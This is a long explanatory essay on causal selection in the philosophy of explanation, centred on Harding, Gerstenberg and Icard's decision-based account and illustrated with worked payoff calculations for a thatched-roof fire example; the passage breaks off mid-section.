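# Explanations as guides to where to intervene: does a good causal explanation cite the facts a listener's decision depends on?

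## What does it mean for an explanation to show where to intervene?

A causal explanation names one or more causes of an event. Any event has far more causes than a speaker could list, so the speaker has to choose among them. Philosophers and psychologists use the term "causal selection" for singling out one or a few causes as "the" cause, or as the ones worth citing. According to one of several theories of causal selection, a good explanation cites the causal facts that the listener's decisions depend on. People often have to decide what to change, so such an explanation will often show them where an intervention would work.

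Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, apply their theory to a case in which a thatched house catches fire during a drought and a neighbour asks why. He knows that the roof was thatched and that it had not rained for some time, but he knows too little about fires to tell whether either fact contributed to this one. Suppose both did, so that the house would not have burned with a different roof or in a wet season. Then "because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are both true answers. But the neighbour's own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to pay for a new one. He needs to hear about the thatch, because if he hears only about the drought, he still won't know whether thatch is dangerous.

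### The fire as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with rules stating how the value of each depends on the others. A model of the fire needs only three yes-or-no variables: whether the roof is thatched, whether there is a drought, and whether the house burns. The first two get their values from outside the model, and the third depends on them. This dependence runs in one direction only, so thatching a roof can make a house burn, but burning a house does not make its roof thatched. Modellers usually write such rules as structural equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) warns against reading these as ordinary equations, which mean the same from right to left.

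The modeller chooses which variables to include. This model leaves out the spark, the oxygen and the distance to the nearest well, but a different modeller could include them. Halpern and Pearl, whose *Causes and Explanations* is the source of much of this apparatus, count this freedom as an advantage. People who disagree about what caused an event can then argue about which model represents the situation better, as they already do in ordinary and legal disputes.

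The neighbour knows the value of every variable. What he lacks is the rule for the fire. Harding and colleagues allow him four candidates, on the assumption that he at least knows that neither thatch nor drought prevents fires:

| The house | Only thatch matters | Only drought matters | Fire takes both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thatch, drought (the house that burned) | fire | fire | fire | fire |
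| Thatch, no drought | fire | no fire | no fire | fire |
| No thatch, drought | no fire | fire | no fire | fire |
| No thatch, no drought | no fire | no fire | no fire | no fire |

He has seen only the top row, where the four rules agree, so he can't learn from the ruins which rule holds and has to ask. A case has a conjunctive structure if the effect occurs only when both causes are present, as in the third column of rules, and a disjunctive structure if either cause alone is enough, as in the last column. In Harding and colleagues' story, the true rule is the conjunctive one.

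### Interventions and actual causes

An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the rules for all the others unchanged. Replacing thatch with tiles is an intervention on the roof. In the table, it moves a house from the first row to the third but keeps it in the same column. This prevents the fire in the column where fire requires both causes, but not in the column where only drought matters.

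Intervening on a thing differs from observing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, barometer readings go together with storms because both depend on air pressure, but turning the needle by hand does not change the weather. It also matters that everything else stays as it was. If the roofers also cleared the dry brush from around the house, and the house then survived the summer, nobody could tell whether the tiles had saved it. An intervention need not be made by a person. A gale that tore off the thatch would count as an intervention on the roof, provided that it brought no rain, which would itself affect the risk of fire.

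Having defined interventions, we can define an actual cause as a particular event that contributed causally to another particular event. The simplest check is the "but for" test. Under the conjunctive rule, the house would not have burned if either the thatch or the drought had been absent, so both were actual causes.

The test fails under the disjunctive rule. The drought and the thatch would each have been enough for a fire without the other, so neither passes, and the fire seems to have had no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The usual repair is to run the test with something else held at a value it did not actually have. If there had been no drought, the thatch would have made the difference, so it counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning the drought does too.

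Getting the repair exactly right is hard, because some cases that look much the same call for a different verdict. The encyclopedia's entry on the metaphysics of causation describes a terminally ill patient who dies of an accidental overdose of morphine. She would have died of the disease without the overdose, so the overdose fails the "but for" test just as the thatch did. Yet nearly everyone judges that the overdose killed her and the disease did not. Philosophers have proposed many definitions to sort such cases. Harding and colleagues can use any definition that counts both events as causes when an effect is overdetermined.

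Overdetermination can also make a cause a poor place to intervene. If either thatch or drought was enough for the fire, the thatch was a cause, but tiles would not have saved the house that summer. They would protect a house only in years without drought. Harding and colleagues stipulate that the neighbour would want a new roof in this case too, which is reasonable if droughts are rare where he lives but doubtful if they come every year.

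A token-level relation holds between particular events, such as this thatch and this fire, while a type-level relation holds between kinds of factor, such as thatch and house fires. The encyclopedia's examples are "The drought caused the famine" for the first and "Drowsy driving causes crashes" for the second. Either can hold without the other. If a golfer's ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole, hitting the tree caused the hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not in general cause holes-in-one. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, though nobody has ever drunk one. The neighbour asks about one fire, but he needs a type-level answer because he wants to protect his own house. He can draw that answer from the fire only if the rule that governed the burnt house also governs his.

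### Which cause to cite, and for whom

Thatch and drought are both actual causes of the fire, so neither answer is truer than the other. Causal selection is the further step of singling out one factor as the cause. Woodward's example in *What Explains Causal Selection?* is a lit match dropped on dry leaves. People readily agree that the match and the dry leaves both had something to do with the fire, but they still call the match its cause. To select one factor, they must already have a looser notion of causation under which all the factors are causally relevant.

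Faye (2007), in *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation*, gives the example of lightning striking a wooden farmhouse. The farmer may regard the lightning as the real cause, while the insurance company may think the real cause is a defective lightning conductor. Faye holds that the whole network of causal conditions exists independently of their interests, which affect only which part of it they mention.

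The notion of a decision problem makes "interests" more precise. A decision problem consists of the acts open to someone and how good the outcome of each would be for them in each way the world might be. The neighbour can replace the roof or keep it, and the ways the world might be are the four rules in the table. Given his preferences, replacing is better wherever thatch contributes to fires, and keeping is better where only drought does. "Only drought matters" and "fire takes both" differ in whether thatch is a cause, and the better act differs too. "Only thatch matters" and "fire takes both" differ in whether drought is a cause, but the better act is the same. In this sense, his decision depends on whether thatch is a cause and not on whether drought is.

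The best cause to cite depends on the listener's decision, even when the fire is the same. If the neighbour had been deciding whether to move to a wetter district, the drought would have been the cause to cite.

### Three claims that sound alike

The statement that explanations show people where to intervene can mean at least three things:

- (a) Causal knowledge is useful for control.
- (b) People tend to cite the cause that is best to act on.
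- (c) An explanation is good to the extent that it improves the listener's decision.

Claim (a) is about causal knowledge, not conversation. Cases like the barometer support it, since someone who knows only that low readings go with storms might try to prevent a storm by moving the needle, a mistake that knowing the causes would prevent. Causes that nobody can change count against it. Knowing that the moon's gravity moves the tides, for example, gives no one any control over them. The entry on manipulability replies that physics still allows us to work out how the tides would differ if the moon's pull did. That preserves a link between causation and hypothetical control, but it gives a harbour master no way to change the tides. The sensible version of (a) is therefore a generalisation with exceptions, which is hard to dispute. It is much weaker than the theory that causation itself should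 be understood in terms of manipulation, which philosophers have disputed a great deal.

Claim (b) describes what speakers do, so evidence about speakers can settle it. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) propose a version in which people choose explanations that are true and give the listener useful information, and in doing so communicate the best interventions. This proposal would gain support if people cited a different cause when only the listener's goals or available actions changed, and lose support if they cited the same cause whatever the listener could do about it.

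A single match between the cited cause and the best intervention is weak evidence that people choose causes to guide intervention, because other accounts predict the same choice. If people are told that the neighbour can change his roof but not the weather, most would probably mention the thatch. But they might mention it because thatched roofs are unusual and dry summers are not. Woodward considers several rival accounts, including the idea that people favour causes that best balance being necessary for the effect with being sufficient for it. Woodward also argues that people sometimes select a cause that isn't the best target for intervention. People could still tend to select the best target, provided that such failures are not too common.

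Claim (c) sets a standard for good explanations. Harding and colleagues measure an explanation by how much better the listener's choice turns out with it than without it, and they count no other merit separately. On this view, if good explanations tend to be simple, or to tell people things they did not know, that has to be because such explanations are more useful or take less effort to give and understand. Claim (c) does not follow from (a), because a person could agree that causal knowledge is useful for control and still think usefulness irrelevant to the quality of an explanation. It does not follow from (b) either, because speakers might habitually mention the most useful cause out of politeness, while the quality of an explanation depended on something else. And (b) does not follow from (c), which could be true even in a population of poor explainers who never cite the useful cause.

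Claim (c) is the strongest of the three, because (a) and (b) tolerate exceptions, whereas one clearly good explanation that didn't help with any of the listener's decisions would count against (c). It also has the most opponents, including the philosopher Michael Strevens, whom Harding and colleagues quote. He compares the conventions of communication to the atmospheric distortion that astronomers study in order to see past it to the stars. Potochnik takes a middle position in *Scientific Explanation*, holding that an explanation must fit both the world and its audience, since it has to be able to produce understanding in people. On this view the listener is essential, but an explanation isn't judged by whether it helps the listener decide.

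Judgements of quality would support (c) if they reversed between the same two true answers when the listener's decision changed, as they do when the neighbour thinks of moving rather than re-roofing. A difference in quality that no decision explains would count against it. Suppose the person asking has a slate roof, lives in a rainy valley and is merely curious. If an account that mentions both thatch and drought is still better for him than one that mentions the thatch alone, the reason can't be a choice he faces about roofs or moving. Harding and colleagues reply that a decision problem can be very abstract, and may stand for a general interest in what would change the outcome. This reply keeps the curious man within the theory, but if any interest at all may count as a decision, nothing could ever count against (c). Its defenders must therefore be able to specify the listener's decision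 problem before they look at which explanation seems best.

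## Why have philosophers linked explaining with being able to change things?

In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood describes a car that skids on a corner and overturns. The driver thinks the cause was taking the corner too fast. The county surveyor, who looks after the road, thinks it was a fault in the road's surface or slope, and the manufacturer thinks it was a fault in the car's design. Each names the condition he could have controlled. Collingwood concluded from such cases that, for any given person, the cause of a thing is whichever of its conditions that person can produce or prevent.

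Collingwood meant this principle for only one of the three senses he found in the word "cause". In what he took to be the original sense, causing people to act means giving them a motive. In an example from Popa (2016), *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation*, the forecast of a snowstorm leads someone to cancel a trip. In the practical sense, which belongs to medicine and engineering, a cause is something we can produce or prevent, and by doing so produce or prevent something else. Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, describes such causes as handles. In the theoretical sense, a cause guarantees its effect whatever else is true, but Collingwood thought this sense confused and believed that physicists did not need the word at all.

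Collingwood's principle implies that an event has no cause, in the practical sense, for someone who can control none of its conditions. He accepted this consequence, writing that "for a mere spectator there are no causes", but most later philosophers have rejected it. He even thought that doctors would denounce as a sham any claim to have found the cause of a disease unless it came with a treatment. As Strandin points out, this seems to rule out discovering the genetic cause of an untreatable disease.

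Strandin also offers a milder reading, on which the conditions of the crash are objective and only the choice of which one to call "the cause" depends on the person. On this reading, Collingwood's principle is a rule for causal selection, though an incomplete one. The driver could have gone slower, bought better tyres or taken another route, and the rule doesn't determine which of these he should name. The rule also concerns what a person can control himself, which may not be what he should mention to someone else. If the driver is explaining the crash to the surveyor, his own speed may be the wrong thing to bring up.

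### Recipes

Douglas Gasking's "Causation and Recipes" (1955) explained causation in terms of the techniques people in general have, rather than the abilities of individuals. Gasking wanted to explain why causation runs in one direction. On the leading theory of the time, a cause is an earlier event from which one can deduce the effect using a law. But a piece of iron glows at the same moment it reaches 1,000°C, and people still say that it glows because it is hot, never that it is hot because it glows.

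Gasking's solution, as Strandin sets it out, was that we have a general technique for heating things, putting them on a fire, and when we apply it to iron, the iron glows. We have no general technique for making things glow. In a world where people had one that also heated iron, Gasking thought they would call the glowing the cause of the heat. He extended the idea to causes that nobody could have manipulated. We can say that melting ice caps raised the sea level in a distant geological epoch because people can produce events of that sort, such as melting ice, on a smaller scale.

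Gasking's conditions for causation fail in detail. As Strandin reconstructs them, they require a general technique for producing every cause and forbid one for producing any effect. Nothing could then be both a cause and an effect, so if burning coal caused the heat, the heat could not cause the iron to glow. But Gasking was right that people explain in the direction they can exert control. They can make iron glow by heating it, but they can't make it hot by coating it with luminous paint.

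### One road death, four explainers

The philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson gave a similar example in 1958. A physician might attribute a road death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake block, and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. What each person could control explains some of these answers, since the planner could have had the shrubbery cut and the carriage-builder could have made better brakes. It doesn't explain the barrister's answer, because the barrister could not have made the driver more careful.

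Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, used Hanson's example to explain why philosophers looking for a general rule of causal selection had proposed incompatible rules. Beck held that the cause is the factor we have most control over, while Nagel held that it is often one we don't control. Braithwaite favoured unknown factors and Bohm the most variable ones. Van Fraassen thought their mistake was to look for a single rule, because which factor stands out depends on the interests and background of the person considering the event.

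In van Fraassen's theory, an explanation answers a why-question, and three things determine which question someone is asking. The first is the topic, the fact to be explained. The second is the contrast class, the set of alternatives to that fact. Asking why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear calls for a different answer from asking why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve. The third is a relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. Suppose a father asks why the porch light is on, and his son says that the switch is closed and current is reaching the bulb. The answer is cheeky if the father wants to know whether they are expecting company, but sensible if the two of them are rewiring the house.

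Van Fraassen thought a change of context could even reverse the direction of an explanation. Normally a tower's height explains the length of its shadow, not the other way round. In his story, a man kills the woman he loves and then builds a tower on the spot, just high enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love. Here the shadow seems to explain the tower's height. But causation still runs in the usual direction, because the man's wishes about the shadow determined the tower's height, which determined the shadow's length. Van Fraassen himself says the relevant factor here is a person's desire.

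In 1987 Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen had put no limits on the relevance relation, so anything could explain anything else if the right relation were chosen. Suppose an astrologer explains the road death by the position of Jupiter at the victim's birth. The formal definition allows a context in which planetary positions are the relevant kind of factor. Van Fraassen did say that a factor must be scientifically relevant before it can be relevant to an explanation, which would exclude Jupiter, but he left it to science to determine which relations count. His tests for comparing answers don't solve the problem either. One test favors answers that make the topic more likely relative to its alternatives, and the fact that the barometer has fallen does this for a storm. Only the relevance relation can exclude the barometer, so the theory depends heavily on the part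 he left undefined.

Harding and colleagues reply to this objection that Hanson's four explainers do not need four relations. All of them cite parts of one causal model of the accident, and each factor is related to the death in the same way, as a cause. The explanations differ because the listeners differ, and readers infer who the listeners are from the speakers' jobs. The physician is presumably writing an autopsy report for the police, the barrister is addressing a jury, and the carriage-builder is talking to engineers who will design the next model. To separate the speaker's job from the listener's needs, Harding and colleagues imagine that the physician happened to see the crash and has to testify about whether the driver was distracted. It would not help if she described the victim's internal injuries.

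The planner's and the mechanic's answers are compatible, although van Fraassen argued that they cannot be combined. His reason was that the planner keeps the bad brakes fixed and imagines the shrubbery gone, while the mechanic keeps the shrubbery fixed and imagines better brakes. Nobody can do both in a single act of imagination, but the two conclusions don't conflict. If the accident took both an obscured view and bad brakes, either removing the shrubbery or fixing the brakes would have prevented it. One conjunctive model contains both facts, just as the conjunctive rule for the burnt house covers both the thatch and the drought.

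The reply works for Hanson's case, but it ties explanation closely to causes, and van Fraassen gave examples from science that he thought did not fit. Observations of Brownian motion, the jittering of particles in a fluid, give the number of molecules in a mole of gas. Separate measurements of electrolysis give the number of electron charges needed to deposit a mole of certain metals. The two numbers are equal, and physicists explain why by deriving both from the theory of atoms, not by tracing the experiments back to a shared event. A defender could answer that both results still depend on atomic structure, though it is harder to say what intervening on that structure would mean.

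The reply also doesn't account for the difference between helping someone decide and showing them what to change. The engineers can redesign the brakes. The jurors can't undo the driver's negligence, but they need to hear about it to decide whether to convict.

### Causal facts without a human standpoint

Collingwood and Gasking explained causation itself in terms of what people can do. Critics commonly object that such theories are circular, because manipulating a thing already means causing it to change. They also object that the theories tie causation too closely to people, since there were causes long before there was anyone to manipulate them.

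The approach still fails if it appeals to free choice. On Menzies and Price's (1993) theory, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. But an experimenter could freely choose to set a barometer's needle to match the air pressure, and storms would still follow low readings. A doctor could freely give her patients a useless drug, and they might recover because being given a pill raised their hopes. In both cases the outcome varies with what the agent freely changes, though neither the needle nor the drug affects it.

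Interventionists such as James Woodward therefore rely on interventions, which need not involve an agent. As Popa explains, Woodward's definition also rules out any change that affects the outcome by another route. The experimenter's act doesn't count as an intervention, because the needle still follows the pressure. The doctor's act doesn't count either, because handing over a pill affects recovery even if the drug does nothing. Since the definition uses causal terms, someone who lacked the idea of causation could not learn it from the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the definition can still be illuminating, as tracing connections between related concepts often is.

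Interventionists give up on defining causation in non-causal terms, which lets them treat causal facts as independent of us. Even when the universe was too hot for atoms, one thing could cause another. To say that it did is to say what would have changed under an intervention, though nobody existed to make one.

Woodward and Hitchcock applied this idea to explanation in 2003. In a passage quoted by Harding and colleagues, they hold that explaining a phenomenon means providing what is needed to answer various questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who can explain why the thatched house burned can also say how it would have fared with a tiled roof, or in a wet summer. Anyone who wants to prevent fires can use these answers, and such uses are a large part of why we value causal knowledge. But the answers would be just as true if nobody cared about fires.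 So Woodward and Hitchcock can value explanations for the control they offer without making the causal facts depend on anyone's ability to use them.

They do not include a way to decide which questions matter most, and no speaker could answer them all. Woodward has argued elsewhere that some causal relations are more valuable because they continue to hold when other conditions change, but this standard does not depend on who is asking. Harding and colleagues propose using facts about the listener to make that choice.

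### What is the concept of an actual cause for?

Other philosophers have thought that the gap does not need filling, at least not by a theory of causation. John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that philosophers have no right to call just one of them the cause. David Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, accepted that people often single out one cause as "the" cause, but wrote, "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination." He did not deny that such principles exist, but he thought a theory of causation could leave them out.

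Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, took nearly the opposite view, that selection is what makes the concept of an actual cause worth having. In their example, Assassin poisons Victim's drink while Backup stands by, ready to poison it if Assassin does not. Victim drinks and dies. A causal model of the case needs only a few rules: Backup acts only if Assassin doesn't, the drink contains poison if either of them acts, and Victim dies if it does. With these rules, one can predict what will happen in any combination of circumstances, work out the effect of interfering at any point, and say how things might have gone differently. Nobody needs more than this for prediction or for deciding what to do. Yet people also judge that Assassin caused the death and Backup did not, and Hitchcock and Knobe ask what purpose this judgement could serve.

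Hitchcock and Knobe argue that a causal model provides more possibilities than anyone can use. A student who failed a test might have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, if the Earth's gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. All of these may be true, but only the last is worth her attention. In their account, the model includes everything someone could manipulate to change the outcome, while the actual causes are the things someone should manipulate. They use "actual cause" more narrowly than Harding and colleagues, who apply it to every event that contributed.

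To support this account, they first look at which factors people call causes. They argue that people favour abnormal factors, meaning ones that are rare or that break a moral norm, a legal norm or a norm about how something ought to work. When something abnormal happens, people readily imagine a more normal event in its place, and if the outcome would then have been different, they judge the abnormal event to be a cause. People are much less likely to imagine an abnormal event in place of a normal one, so they tend to overlook normal causes.

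In an earlier experiment by Knobe and Fraser, for example, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and later she has none left to write down an important message. One group of participants rated their agreement that the professor caused the problem, and another group rated the same statement about the assistant. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant, even though she would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one.

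To test whether participants were simply blaming the professor, Hitchcock and Knobe used cases in which a norm is broken but there is nothing to blame anyone for. They had 3,422 participants, of whom 327 were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. In one case, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug, a pharmacist also approves it, as he is allowed to, and the patient recovers. Participants' average agreement that the decision caused the recovery was 3.9 for the doctor and 2.5 for the pharmacist. The doctor's rating is just below the midpoint, so on balance participants did not quite agree that even the doctor caused the recovery, but the difference is clear. In another case, a machine short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. The average ratings were 4.9 for the red wire and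 2.7 for the black wire. The philosophers showed the same pattern in both cases. Blame can't fully explain this pattern, because people don't blame wires.

Having described the habit, Hitchcock and Knobe argue that it is useful, for reasons that vary with the kind of norm:

- Rare factors: suppose a reviewer rejects a paper for using the word "and" more than three times on a page. The author could have avoided the rejection by avoiding the word, but this would not help with other reviewers. Making sure that papers go to reviewers without such views works far more generally.
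- Moral norms: the receptionist would have had a pen if someone had stopped the professor, or if someone had stopped the assistant. Stopping the professor is better, because it corrects a wrong instead of inconveniencing a person who did nothing wrong.
- Proper functioning: if a factory worker whose job is to oil the machines forgets to do it, a manager could tell a colleague to do it instead. But the rest of the production line depends on that colleague doing her own job, so something else might go wrong.

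In each case, the better plan is to make the abnormal thing normal. Hitchcock and Knobe conclude that when people call abnormal factors causes, they direct attention to generally good targets for intervention. They do not claim that people consciously look for the best target, that the habit arose because it was useful, or that it always leads to the best choice.

### From the purpose of a concept to the quality of an explanation

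The murder shows that an actual cause can be a poor target for intervention. A bodyguard who stopped only Assassin would not have saved Victim, because Backup would have poisoned the drink instead. Hitchcock and Knobe can answer that people judge such cases by imagining a more normal version without Backup, and that stopping poisoners is usually a good way to prevent poisonings. That is a reasonable defence of having the concept of an actual cause, but a bodyguard who relied on it here would still have failed to protect Victim.

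It is also doubtful that the murder and the pens raise the same question. People pass over the assistant even though she contributed to the shortage. Backup contributed nothing to the death, so people who deny that he caused it are not selecting among its causes. Harding and colleagues hold that selection starts only once it is settled which events contributed. On this view, someone could agree with Hitchcock and Knobe about why people pick out the professor while thinking that we distinguish Assassin from Backup for some other reason, such as deciding whom to punish.

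Even if people single out causes in order to find good targets for intervention, it doesn't follow that a particular explanation is good only if it points to one. Speed limits exist to prevent accidents, but a driver who exceeds the limit on an empty road has still broken it, because the purpose of the rule justifies having it but doesn't determine whether someone has broken it. Hitchcock and Knobe understand their claim in much this way. They distinguish the criteria people use for calling something a cause from the reason those criteria are worth using, and targets for intervention are part of only the reason. Their argument therefore gives some support to the idea that people tend to cite good targets, but it can't establish that an explanation is better the more it improves the listener's decision.

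Sometimes a purpose sets the standard for individual cases. Knives are for cutting, so a blunt knife is a bad one however well other knives cut. Explanations can be judged the same way if a speaker chooses her words for a particular listener, since we can then ask whether those words helped him. But if a shared sense of what is normal decides what she ought to cite, explanations are more like speed limits, which apply even where breaking them would be safe. Harding and colleagues take the first view, so they can judge each explanation by its usefulness. This depends on their premise that explaining is meant to help listeners achieve their goals, which Potochnik, who ties explanation to understanding, need not accept.

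The two views would give different answers in a modified version of the pen story. Suppose the person asking why the pens ran out manages the administrative assistants. She has no authority over professors, who ignore reminders anyway, but she can tell her staff to bring their own pens. If explanations are judged by their usefulness to the listener, the best answer for her is that an assistant took one of the last pens, but if they are judged by normality, the answer should still be the professor, because he broke the rule. The original experiment can't decide between these views because its participants rated statements about who caused the problem, rather than choosing an answer for someone who had to decide what to do.

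## How can the quality of an explanation be measured by the listener's decision?

Judging explanations by their usefulness requires a way to measure usefulness, and earlier formal accounts measured other things. In 1980, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that an explanation is information that would have made the event less surprising to the listener if the listener had known it beforehand. This definition counts some facts as explanations even though they are not causes. Suppose someone knows that birth control pills prevent pregnancy but doesn't know that men can't become pregnant. Hearing that a certain man takes the pills would make it less surprising to her that he isn't pregnant, but the pills don't explain it.

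Halpern and Pearl do require an explanation to cite a cause, but their conditions exclude the answer that the neighbour with the thatched roof needs. The explanation must cite a fact the listener does not already know, and that fact must be a cause in every situation he thinks possible where it is true. "Because the roof was thatched" fails both conditions. The neighbour already knows that the burnt house had a thatched roof, and he thinks it possible that only drought matters, in which case the thatch was not a cause.

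*Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a short version of Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard's account, considers the reply that the news is the causal connection, which the neighbour did not know. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't help a speaker choose between answers. Halpern and Pearl score an explanation by the probability that it meets their conditions, given that the fact it cites is true. If we drop the requirement that an explanation be news, thatch and drought both score 3/4, because each is a cause under three of the four equally likely rules. These scores would be the same whether the neighbour was thinking of re-roofing or moving away.

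### What a listener learns from "because"

Harding and colleagues build on the rational speech act framework, in which linguists and psychologists model a conversation as a series of agents who reason about one another. The first is a literal listener, who takes a statement at its literal meaning. In Harding and colleagues' model, "the house burned because the roof was thatched" means that the thatch was an actual cause of the fire. The listener starts with a probability for each situation he thinks possible. When he hears the statement, he drops every situation in which it would be false and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion, so that they add up to 1.

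Even this simple listener can learn more than the speaker states. Suppose a woman comes home with a tan and a friend asks how she got it. He knows that a trip to Rome would have tanned her if it was sunny there, and that a tanning salon would have tanned her in any weather. Five combinations of Rome, sun and salon would explain the tan. When she answers "because I was in Rome", he can rule out the three in which Rome was not a cause. It was sunny in both of the remaining two, so he learns that Rome was sunny, which she did not mention.

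The neighbour, by contrast, is unsure only which of the four rules for the fire is true, and he gives each a probability of 1/4. "Because the roof was thatched" rules out "only drought matters", and "because there was a drought" rules out "only thatch matters". Either answer leaves him with three rules at 1/3 each, including the true one, that a fire needs both drought and thatch, so the two answers are equally informative.

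### From beliefs to a choice

Harding and colleagues give the neighbour simple payoffs. Replacing the roof is worth 0 under every rule. Keeping it is worth +1 if only drought matters, because he avoids a needless expense, and −1 under the other three rules, because his roof is then dangerous. They do not calculate numerical results for this example, so the figures below are new calculations from their payoffs and formulas.

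The neighbour first calculates the expected payoff of each act by averaging its payoffs over the rules he still thinks possible. Before he hears an explanation, keeping the roof has an expected payoff of (−1 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 4, or −0.5. If he hears "because the roof was thatched", only rules under which thatch is dangerous remain, so this falls to −1. If he instead hears "because there was a drought", it rises from −0.5 to (1 − 1 − 1) / 3, or about −0.33.

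Real people do not always choose the act with the higher expected payoff. Harding and colleagues allow for this by making the probability of each act proportional to e raised to the power β × (its expected payoff), where β measures how rational the listener is. If β is 0, he chooses at random, and as β grows he chooses the better act more and more reliably. Replacing has an expected payoff of 0, so for a neighbour with β = 1 the formula comes to:

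probability of keeping the roof = e^V / (1 + e^V), where V is the expected payoff of keeping it.

Fire in fact requires both thatch and drought, so his payoff from keeping the roof will be −1. His true expected payoff is therefore minus the probability that he keeps it.

| What he hears | Value of keeping, as he sees it | Chance that he keeps the roof | His true expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
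| Nothing | −0.50 | 38% | −0.38 |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | −1.00 | 27% | −0.27 |
| "Because there was a drought" | −0.33 | 42% | −0.42 |

The thatch answer improves his prospects by about 0.11. The drought answer is true but makes them slightly worse, because it eliminates one of the rules under which thatch is dangerous. This raises the probability of the one rule under which thatch is safe from 1/4 to 1/3.

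A helpful speaker can do this calculation herself. Harding and colleagues assume that she knows the true rule and wants only to help, so she chooses the answer that gives the listener the highest true payoff, minus a penalty for the effort of producing and understanding it. If she said that the house burned because of both the thatch and the drought, he would be left with only the true rule. But he would still value keeping the roof at −1, so he would do no better than after the shorter answer, and she should give that one instead.

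The same penalty also applies to the choice of wording. If a short circuit caused a fire and was also the most noteworthy event of the year, both descriptions refer to the same event, but the listener has to work harder to identify it from the second. Harding and colleagues point out that the second could be better for someone who knows about the event but has never heard the term "short circuit".

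A speaker who isn't sure what the listener is deciding can add up the payoffs of several possible decisions, each weighted by its probability. If she has no idea what he is deciding, she can substitute what Harding and colleagues call a manipulation game, in which the listener scores by picking a variable that would change the outcome.

### When a true answer changes nothing

The two answers have different effects only if the neighbour sometimes makes the worse choice. Harding and colleagues write that, for any β greater than 0, he is more likely to replace the roof after the thatch answer than after the drought answer. This is true for every finite β, but the gap shrinks as β grows. With β = 10, his payoffs are about −0.007 with no explanation, −0.00005 after the thatch answer and −0.03 after the drought answer. A perfect maximiser, whose β is infinite, replaces the roof whatever he hears,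 because keeping it has a negative expected payoff in all three rows. His payoff is always 0, so neither answer helps him. This matters because Harding and colleagues set β to infinity in most of their examples.

Changing the payoffs can restore the difference. Suppose keeping a harmless roof is worth +4 to the neighbour instead of +1, perhaps because he would hate to spend money for nothing. Without an explanation, a perfect maximiser now keeps his roof, since keeping it is worth (−1 + 4 − 1 − 1) / 4 = +0.25 on average. The thatch answer makes him replace it, while the drought answer makes him even more inclined to keep it.

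The table shows his choice and his true payoff for three values of keeping a harmless roof.

| Value of keeping a harmless roof | No explanation | "Because the roof was thatched" | "Because there was a drought" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | replaces, 0 | replaces, 0 | replaces, 0 |
| +2.5 | replaces, 0 | replaces, 0 | keeps, −1 |
| +4 | keeps, −1 | replaces, 0 | keeps, −1 |

In the middle row, the drought answer does harm. It is true, but it persuades him to keep a roof he would have replaced if she had said nothing. So the thatch answer is never worse than the drought answer here, but it is better than silence only in the bottom row.

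Decision theorists have a similar measure, the value of information. Information is valuable to a person to the extent that she expects to choose better with it than without it, so an answer that couldn't change her choice has no value to her. The linguist Robert van Rooij applied this idea to language in "Questioning to Resolve Decision Problems" (2003). He argued that people ask questions to help them resolve the decisions they face, and that we can use those decisions to work out what a question means. For example, a tourist who asks where she can buy a newspaper needs to hear of only one shop, while a person compiling a guidebook could ask in the same words and need a full list.

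Value of information also shows which causal question the neighbour should ask. In the version where keeping a harmless roof is worth +4, suppose he could ask whether thatch was a cause. He thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the answer is yes, in which case he would replace the roof and avoid a loss of 1, so the question is worth 0.75 to him. If he asked instead whether drought was a cause, a yes would not change his choice. A no would mean that only thatch matters, so he would replace the roof and again avoid a loss of 1, but he gives this a chance of only 1/4, so the question is worth 0.25.

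With the original payoffs, the thatch question is worth 0.25 and the drought question is worth nothing. The thatch question has value only because the answer might be no, in which case he could keep his roof. The actual answer is yes, which only confirms what he was already going to do. So a perfect maximiser can have good reason to ask a question and then get a true answer that has no value by Harding and colleagues' measure.

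This seems wrong, because he would surely be glad to know. A defender could say that he faces other decisions, such as what to put on a new barn, or that he is not a perfect maximiser and may back out when he sees the roofer's bill. Both are plausible for real people, but then judging the answer to be good relies on facts about him that the payoff table leaves out.

The two measures also differ in whose knowledge they use. The neighbour has to value information by his own probabilities, before he knows the answer. If he is a perfect maximiser, he never expects free information to harm him, because he could always ignore it. Harding and colleagues measure how good an answer is by what actually happens to him, given the true rule that the speaker knows. By that measure a true answer can do harm, as the drought answer does when keeping a harmless roof is worth +2.5.

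### Learning from what the speaker left out

So far the neighbour has been a literal listener, who takes the speaker's words at face value. Harding and colleagues add a pragmatic listener, who also asks why she gave this answer rather than another. He starts from the same probabilities as the literal listener, but multiplies the probability of each situation by the chance that a helpful speaker would have given this answer in it.

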